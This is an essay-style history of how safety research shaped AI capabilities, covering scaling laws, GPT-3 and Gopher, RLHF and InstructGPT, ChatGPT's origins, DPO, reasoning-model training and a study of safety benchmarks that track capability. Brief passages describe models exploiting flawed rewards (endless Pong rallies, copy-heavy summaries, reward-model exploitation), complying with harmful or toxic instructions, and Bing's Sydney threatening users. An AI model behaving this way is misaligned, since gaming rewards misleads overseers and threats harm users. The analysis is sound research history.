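The argument that a safety-minded company should train larger models first assumes that its lead will last and that it will use the lead for safety work. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 and began offering outside developers access to the model two weeks later. Competitors could learn from the paper what to copy, and OpenAI used some of whatever lead it had to start a business.

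GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 specialised chips in a new supercomputer that Microsoft was supplying. According to Hao, researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and some argued that a more gradual increase would be more scientific. The company's leaders supported him, though for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

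GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate into English and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen writes that researchers showed remarkably little interest when it appeared. This complicates the description of GPT-3 as the start of the race. It changed some researchers' plans at once, but most executives weren't persuaded until ChatGPT came out.

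### A curve that made spending predictable

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, Amodei and Radford among them, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss of each one. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They found that when there is enough data and training time, loss depends on the number of parameters, N, as follows:

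L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion, that they chose to fit the measurements. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16 per cent. The percentage is the same whether the model grows from one million parameters to ten million or from one billion to ten billion.

For a model the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, meaning the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10. With ten times as many parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the probability about 1 in 7. At the size of GPT-3, they are 1.60 and 1 in 5. These are the formula's values for models with ample data, not measurements of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The loss falls steadily as models grow, but halving it by size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

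Loss fell in a similar way with more data and with more computing power. The paper's summary, reprinted in *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, reports trends across more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of ending. Design details such as a model's depth and width made little difference within reasonable limits.

Scaling laws made it easier to justify spending a lot of money on training. Previously, a company that paid for a huge training run was betting that the model would turn out better than a small one. Now it could train a series of cheap models and use their losses to estimate the loss of an expensive one. In a passage that *Just Pivot to AI* quotes, Anthropic wrote that several of its founders developed scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". According to OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, Altman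 made the same point about OpenAI's strategy when he told the head of Y Combinator that at some point "you have to just look at the scaling laws" and keep going.

Companies could use the loss curve to plan for the cost of their next model, but not to predict its abilities or dangers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Anthropic researchers including Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, examined this problem. One of its examples was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model got 80 per cent. The researchers, some of whom had discovered the curve two years earlier, believed that predictable loss, together with the appearance of useful abilities, was driving the rapid development of large models.

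Kaplan and his colleagues were wrong about how best to divide additional computing power between model size and training text. They advised a developer with ten times more computing power to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so the same developer should increase each a little over threefold. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for reducing the size of training steps in runs of different lengths, which distorted the comparison.

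To test their result, Hoffmann and his colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained on only 300 billion tokens, although the two took about the same computing power to train. GPT-3 had also been trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty. After the correction, loss still fell predictably with scale, and developers now knew how to train a better model with the same computing power.

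### Who favoured scaling

Safety arguments were only one reason why OpenAI scaled up its models. Microsoft's money and Altman's ambition were others, and neither depended on a plan to teach machines human values. In April 2019, according to Hao, OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions about them. Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft about investing in OpenAI, and the demonstration won him over just enough. A review of Hao's book in The Nation (2025) notes that she presents scaling as a core part of OpenAI's business model and of Altman's agenda.

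Others had also found that larger models and more data brought steady gains. In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google reported that image recognition kept improving as they increased the training set to 300 million pictures. That December, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed that error fell as a power law as training data grew, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design on which every GPT is based, in 2017. Kaplan's team later studied transformers over a much wider range of scales and worked out how to divide a computing budget, but the basic pattern was already public.

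Amodei's belief in scale came partly from working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014 and 2015. He has said that he first noticed there how reliably larger models trained on more data did better. He argued for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis in a long, unpublished document, which Ngo dates to about 2018. He therefore had reasons to expect scaling to work before he needed a model that could discuss human values, though this doesn't make his safety argument insincere.

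Baidu had the power laws in 2017 but didn't build a GPT-3, so publishing the result wasn't enough on its own. At OpenAI, Radford provided the method, Sutskever also believed in scaling, and Altman raised the money, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips at once. His website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei, who had safety motives, seems to have done more than anyone else to decide GPT-3's size and timing, though people without those motives had made it possible.

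Christiano's position is disputed. Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as a supporter of rapidly scaling up GPT-2, which Mallaby thinks set off a dangerous race between companies. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling it up. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that, as he understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI and Irving supported it.

Christiano's earlier writing fits his denial. He had publicly criticised the idea that researchers could do no meaningful work until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like, which is close to the reasoning that Amodei and Irving used. His name is missing from the GPT-2, scaling-laws and GPT-3 papers, but so is Irving's, so this proves little. No document from the time has settled the question. Ngo's complaint holds even if the denial is accurate. He says Christiano never publicly criticised OpenAI's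 direction while working there, so his reputation for careful thought counted in OpenAI's favour.

A second dispute is about the scaling-laws paper, which Ngo thinks did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even a paper so likely to speed up progress. One reader replied, citing evidence, that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months. Another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo withdrew the charge, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the team's leader and the paper's senior author. He was still puzzled that a paper could be published against the wishes of someone in that position.

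He was right to withdraw the claim that Amodei was unwilling to wait, since a six-month delay is a real sacrifice in a field where researchers compete to publish first. But the delay had limited effects. OpenAI could use the results to plan GPT-3 while nobody else had them, and the published paper contained everything a competitor needed.

### Gopher

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, which they saw as feats of engineering, and were training agents in virtual worlds instead. Hassabis thought that language on its own was of limited value because it lacked grounding, meaning a connection to the things words refer to. Irving brought an argument he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". He reasoned that people are grounded and have put what they know into words, so a model can learn much of it from the words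 alone.

According to Mallaby, Irving also knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he couldn't tell his new colleagues. His message was that DeepMind was in a race it hadn't noticed, and Mallaby thinks his arrival "tipped the balance" there. Hao gives some of the credit to GPT-3, whose success persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. The two accounts are compatible, since Irving already had the argument and GPT-3's success gave managers a reason to fund the work.

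In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists them both as contacts. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, and set new records on most of the 152 tasks the team tested it on. Scale improved its reading comprehension and fact-checking most, and its logic and mathematics less. In its announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, DeepMind wrote that more powerful language models had "tremendous potential for building advanced AI systems that can be used safely".

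Irving did use Gopher for safety research. By the time Filan (2022) interviewed him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he had helped to use one language model to find flaws in another and to train a version of Gopher to support its claims with citations. The interview presents these projects as steps towards debate. The larger model therefore made possible experiments that the researchers of 2018 could only have described. But four years after the original proposal, with models thousands of times larger than GPT-1, they were still preparing for debate, which had been a reason to want such models.

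Ngo recalls another argument from his time at DeepMind, that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by trial and error. A model trained on human writing starts with human concepts. If it also works through problems in words, people can read some of its reasoning. On this argument, speeding up language models would be good for safety because it would draw effort away from the more dangerous trial-and-error agents.

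Ngo now doubts that the people who said this meant it. He argues that language models removed a crucial obstacle to more capable AI, and that anyone really afraid of trial-and-error learning wouldn't have gone on to use it on language models through RLHF. His second point is too strong, because a researcher could reasonably think that a small amount of trial and error, applied to a model that already imitates people, is safer than building an agent by trial and error from the start. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic that works on supervising capable models, replied to Ngo that he still considers language models safer than the likely alternatives. He considers it lucky that their written reasoning is fairly easy to monitor.

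Irving has mixed feelings about this period. After he left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for such work were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### The assistant as a laboratory

Anthropic used the argument for stronger models again in its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Askell and colleagues published in December 2021. They wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that most earlier alignment research had dealt with specialised systems, tested a technique on part of the problem or remained theoretical. They thought a researcher who could try to solve a problem directly needed "a good excuse for not doing so". In their view, large language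 models had removed the old excuse that no general-purpose, highly capable AI was available to study.

A pretrained model was not yet an assistant, so Askell and her colleagues had to turn it into one before they could align it. They placed invented conversations, in which an assistant behaved well, before the user's question, and the model continued in the same manner. They tried this with models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the prompt made small models somewhat worse at other tasks but barely affected the performance of the largest ones.

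This result supports the case for studying large models, because an experiment on small ones would have suggested that making a model behave well reduces its ability. Anthropic's largest model was less than a third the size of GPT-3, so the company didn't need to lead the field to run the experiment. Outsiders couldn't easily have done the same work on OpenAI's model, because they could send it prompts but had no access to its parameters.

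In *What just happened?*, Ngo finds the paper's reasoning absurd. He objects that the researchers invented an assistant so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer, and that what they called tackling alignment directly was building the predecessor of Claude. He doesn't claim to know which of them sincerely believed that this would help safety more than capabilities.

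His description is accurate, but an invented test subject can still be useful for research, as this one was. A more serious problem is that the paper's definition of an aligned assistant includes helpfulness. An assistant that does what people ask is both a better product and a better subject for experiments, and under this definition nearly anything that made it more useful could count as progress on alignment.

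## Learning from human feedback and its part in ChatGPT

GPT-3 could write fluently, but it didn't reliably do what people asked. Safety researchers at OpenAI had been working since 2017 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which could help with this, and the company later used it for WebGPT, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. RLHF is the clearest case of a method that researchers developed for safety reasons and a company then put into a mass-market product. It is harder to tell how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, because ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, supervised training and a free website.

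### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with people choosing the better of two answers. Researchers ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), when they asked people to judge short clips of simulated robots.

The researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and a formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

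P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. If the person chose B, the researchers adjust the network to narrow the gap. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

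The reward model saves people a lot of work, because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on 2 million of its own answers using at most about 60,000 human judgements.

To train the language model on these scores, most of the early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general method that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. The training program doesn't use the score alone. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

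R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_start is the answer's probability before this stage of training, p_new is its probability now, and the researchers choose β. Suppose β is 0.2 and training has made a flattering answer with a score of 1.5 twenty times more likely. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.6 and the answer counts for about 0.9. A plainer answer with a score of 1.1 and an unchanged probability has no penalty, so it now counts for more.

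The penalty is necessary because the reward model learned only from the kind of answers people judged. Its scores for very different text are unreliable, so without the penalty the language model may learn to write nonsense that scores well. The penalty also discourages the language model from giving the same safe answer to everything.

### A first step towards supervising stronger systems

Paul Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, explains that the simplest plausible plan for alignment was to have people evaluate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they rated highly. He expected this simple version to run into trouble because people would find some consequences too hard to judge, and because a system might behave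 well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

Debate and iterated amplification were meant to address the first of these problems by having AI help the human judge. Both still need a way to turn an expensive human verdict into a training signal, and RLHF provides one. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it later. He wanted to remove that objection and get them working on the harder problems.

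The papers from the time support his account. Christiano and colleagues presented their 2017 method as a response to worries that the objectives of AI systems would not match human values, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write down a rule for it.

That aim suits safety research, but it also describes much of what customers want from software. Most people can recognize a good letter or a clear explanation, but few could write a formula for one. A method that solved this problem for safety reasons was likely to be commercially useful, whether or not its inventors cared about that.

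### From robots to summaries

Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, worked together on the 2017 project. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games without giving them the true score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose between them, and the programs learned from those choices. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did almost as well as robots trained in the ordinary way on the true score. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and in one game the program never got past the first level.

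In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that a training run cost about $36 in human labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing. These costs were low enough to answer the objection that human feedback was too expensive, at least for simple tasks.

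Earlier researchers had tried learning from comparisons on smaller problems, and Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was to scale it up to modern neural networks. In an early example of how the method can go wrong, a program playing the tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. This happened when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout.

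Christiano wanted to move on to language at once. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype on an older kind of language model, but it didn't look good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was even more convinced that language was the right subject, and in 2018 he started a larger team. Its work led to the 2019 paper in which Ziegler and colleagues repeated the team's safety case for working on language.

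The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For simple matters of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, they needed only 5,000 human comparisons to train a model whose text people preferred to the original's at least 86 per cent of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 judgements, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. The judges liked these summaries better than ones written by humans, but not better than the first three sentences of the original text. The training had worked as designed, but some judges had probably used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the models learned that shortcut along with the judges' preferences.

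Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by working more closely with the people they hired. They gave these workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked how often their judgements matched the researchers' own. They also used much larger models and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those Reddit users had written. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only had supervised training.

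The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can hold more information, and this explained about a third of their improvement over supervised training for models with 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time. The team wrote that it was partly motivated by longer-term worries about AI systems whose mistakes would be subtler and more dangerous than a bad summary.

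Christiano, who by then led the team, recalls polishing the method until it seemed "production-ready". Some of his colleagues then started applying it to OpenAI's products. The safety researchers therefore knew well before ChatGPT that the method had commercial uses, and they helped apply it.

### WebGPT and InstructGPT

For WebGPT, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a simple text browser that let it search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references in its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then trained a reward model on about 21,500 comparisons of answers. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time,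 and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time.

The references had a purpose connected to safety. Checking whether a quoted source backs up a claim is much easier than checking an unsupported claim, so references let people supervise answers on subjects they know little about. Nakano and colleagues worried that a better model would pick out convincing sources and ignore the rest, and suggested debate as a possible remedy. In their acknowledgements, they thank Christiano and Beth Barnes, another researcher who worked on debate at OpenAI, for suggesting the project, and Amodei for proposing factual inaccuracy as a subject.

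In *What just happened?*, Ngo names Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders among the WebGPT researchers who cared about alignment. John Schulman, one of the project's four leaders, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but worked mainly on reinforcement learning in general. Ngo remembers him arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify almost any improvement to a search engine.

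InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team used these answers for supervised fine-tuning. They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 others, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts.

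The full-sized InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and the contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should draw only on the text provided, InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. They wrote somewhat less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic. The team had put helpfulness first during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when they were harmful.

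The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending money on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than spending it on training larger ones. They also described the work as preparation for harder problems, since several proposals for controlling superhuman systems depended on RLHF. But their cost argument would have appealed just as much to a manager with no interest in those proposals.

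Two other groups with strong safety motives built assistants in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's. The researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for harmlessness they asked people to try to get models with up to 52 billion parameters to behave badly. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. Training on both sets largely solved the problem. In a small test, people preferred the assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this. Anthropic soon began replacing some of the human feedback with AI feedback. In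 *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers started with an assistant trained by RLHF to be helpful and used AI feedback to make it harmless.

DeepMind's assistant was Sparrow, which Irving helped to develop after moving from OpenAI. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes it. Like WebGPT, Sparrow could search the web, in this case with Google, and show the results as evidence for its answers. The team gave its human judges a list of specific rules, such as not pretending to be human, and asked them to try to make Sparrow break one. They succeeded 8 per cent of the time. DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, but didn't release it to the public.

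### What ChatGPT took from them

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT examples, converted to dialogue. It then collected comparisons of model responses, used them to train a reward model, and fine-tuned ChatGPT with PPO. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022.

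WebGPT supplied the other half of the design. Schulman's team built both WebGPT and ChatGPT. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already answered questions and was trained with human feedback, but its browsing was unreliable, so ChatGPT did not include it. This secondhand description fits what OpenAI published.

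Neither predecessor was a proper conversational assistant. WebGPT answered one question at a time. Only about 8 per cent of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model were chat, while the largest group, almost half, were requests to write something. The conversations that the trainers invented for the supervised stage were therefore an important addition.

Safety researchers had a large part in developing the method. Christiano left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and Irving left three years before, but their work went into it.

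### RLHF compared with supervised training

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in a comment on Christiano's essay that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That can't be right, because OpenAI had also improved the pretrained model considerably in the two and a half years between them. Christiano thinks supervised training on good conversations would have done nearly as well as RLHF. To judge between them, we need comparisons that apply different later training to the same underlying model.

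InstructGPT's best-known result, which isn't one of these, is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of a 175-billion-parameter model. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites this against Christiano and adds that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, referring to the paper's opening chart. The chart does include a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, but as the baseline against which Ouyang and colleagues scored all the others. They say in both the caption and the text that the small model beat plain GPT-3, and add that the two differed only in size and in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data.

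The result is still impressive, because the small model beat GPT-3 even when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples. But the small model had been trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and GPT-3 with neither. The comparison shows that training a model to follow instructions can matter more than making it a hundred times larger, but it doesn't show how much each method contributed.

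In a more useful comparison from the same paper, people preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to those of the supervised model of the same size about 73 per cent of the time. This corresponds to a difference of one point in the earlier example, which is a substantial but not overwhelming advantage. The figure slightly overstates the benefit of RLHF, because InstructGPT was trained on tens of thousands of rankings on top of the supervised examples, and OpenAI could have spent the same money on more or better examples.

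In the WebGPT experiments, reinforcement learning helped less. People preferred the model trained with it to the purely supervised one 58 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues noted that carefully tuning the supervised model had closed much of the original gap. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked better, and people preferred its answers to a single answer from the supervised model 68 per cent of the time. This method also learns from human comparisons, but without reinforcement learning, so the comparisons were valuable here even though PPO was not the best way to use them.

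Christiano also points to two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. The company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and he had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. However, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on answers from its own models that people had given top marks, so this too compares two ways of using human judgement.

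Google's LaMDA gives some idea of how far a company could get without reinforcement learning. As Bai and colleagues note, Google trained it for conversation with supervised methods and asked people to rate single answers instead of comparing two. In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. As far as anyone can tell, he was wrong, but LaMDA could converse well enough to persuade him. Google had not made it freely available to the public, so nobody knows how it would have responded to millions of people trying to make it misbehave.

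Later research strengthened Christiano's case. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 65 per cent of the time. The pretrained model evidently already had most of the knowledge it needed and only had to learn how to present it. But the researchers acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product and that a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

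Also in 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They showed mathematically that a model trained in the usual way, with the usual penalty, contains an implied score for each answer. This score equals β times the logarithm of p_new / p_start, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. That term cancels out when two answers are compared, so researchers can put the implied scores into the sigmoid formula and train the language model directly on people's choices. In tests with models of up to about 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

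DPO is good evidence that chatbots don't need reinforcement learning, but it is little evidence against the value of human comparisons, which it also uses. Its inventors also started from the mathematics of RLHF, and OpenAI could not have used DPO instead in 2022.

Most of these experiments measured how much people liked the answers to ordinary requests. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also has to worry about its worst answers. RLHF may help more with those, because people can give low ratings to bad behaviour that examples of good answers would not have covered. Habryka and Ngo find support for this in Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and whose bad behaviour they both attribute to a lack of RLHF. It sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users, and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

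The Sydney episode is at most weak evidence that RLHF was necessary. Microsoft didn't publish how it had trained the chatbot, and Habryka was relying on a guess by Gwern Branwen, who had inferred the training method from Sydney's behaviour. Using that same behaviour to show what happens without RLHF is close to circular. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in that it used an early version of GPT-4 and could read web pages, including ones that users had written about it. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, which quickly reduced the problem without any new training.

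RLHF seems to have made ChatGPT noticeably better, and perhaps safer to release, but not to have been necessary for building a chatbot. Christiano puts more weight on the fact that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it when few people knew how far language models had come. He has an interest in this conclusion because it reduces his own responsibility. But text-davinci-002, which also followed instructions, had been available to developers since March 2022 and caused far less excitement. The move from a specialist tool to a free chatbot probably mattered more to the public than the change in training method.

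### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning became far more important to AI capabilities after ChatGPT, but the reward mostly came from automatic checks rather than human comparisons. Developers used this method to train reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own, R1, in January 2025. Developers give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

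DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, used this training without any supervised examples. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent. DeepSeek avoided using a learned reward model because it had found that a language model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes during a long training run. In a later stage of training R1, it did use reward models based on human preferences to make the finished system more helpful and less harmful. RLHF was therefore still part of the process, but it wasn't the source of the new mathematical ability.

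Reinforcement learning also came to use more computing power relative to pretraining. For InstructGPT, it used less than 2 per cent as much as pretraining. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

The training of reasoning models is related to RLHF. DeepSeek's training algorithm is a simplified form of PPO, and it kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But Schulman and his colleagues had developed PPO for games and simulated robots, and Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. Researchers had also used reinforcement learning with automatic scores for translation and summarising since 2015, before anyone applied RLHF to a large language model. The source of reward for reasoning models is closer to that older work,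 and to programs that learn chess or Go by winning, than to RLHF. Christiano and his colleagues had turned to human judgement because many important tasks have no automatic score.

RLHF contributed to reasoning models mainly by giving researchers practical experience. Irving's team had to build much of the infrastructure for training large language models with RLHF, and its successors showed that reinforcement learning could improve such a model without ruining what it had learned in pretraining. OpenAI also had staff who knew how to do it. This experience probably saved OpenAI some time with o1, though nobody has measured how much.

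WebGPT is a closer ancestor of recent agents that use a browser and other tools to carry out tasks. It learned to issue commands and choose its next step based on the results, first by imitating people and then, in some versions, by reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues thought it posed very little danger because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They added that as models became more capable, developers should have to provide stronger proof that web access was safe, even during training.

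## How much safety research also makes models more capable

RLHF made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, but it is the best-known case and might be an exception. Other safety research may also make models more capable if the benchmarks researchers try to improve on actually measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

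### One score for capability

The team took 26 chat models and twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that the average model scored 0 on each test and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models differed, was 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave them the weighting of the twelve tests that spread the models out most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

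capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled result on a test and w is the weight of that test. The squares of the weights add to 1, so equal weights would each be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would then score about 3.5. Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

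Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100 per cent if they are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from a capability test. The team called correlations below 40 per cent low.

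| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a model acting as judge rates more highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | More correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
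| Chatbot Arena | More votes from users comparing two answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harm done in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

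Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The results were similar when the team replaced the capability score with an estimate of the computing power used in training. Tests of what a model knows, such as ETHICS, tended to have high correlations, while tests of how it behaves, such as MACHIAVELLI, had low or negative ones. Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had himself led the creation of ETHICS.

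The scoring method also made a large difference. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent because it also rewards correct answers. Another, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, correlated at 20.1 per cent.

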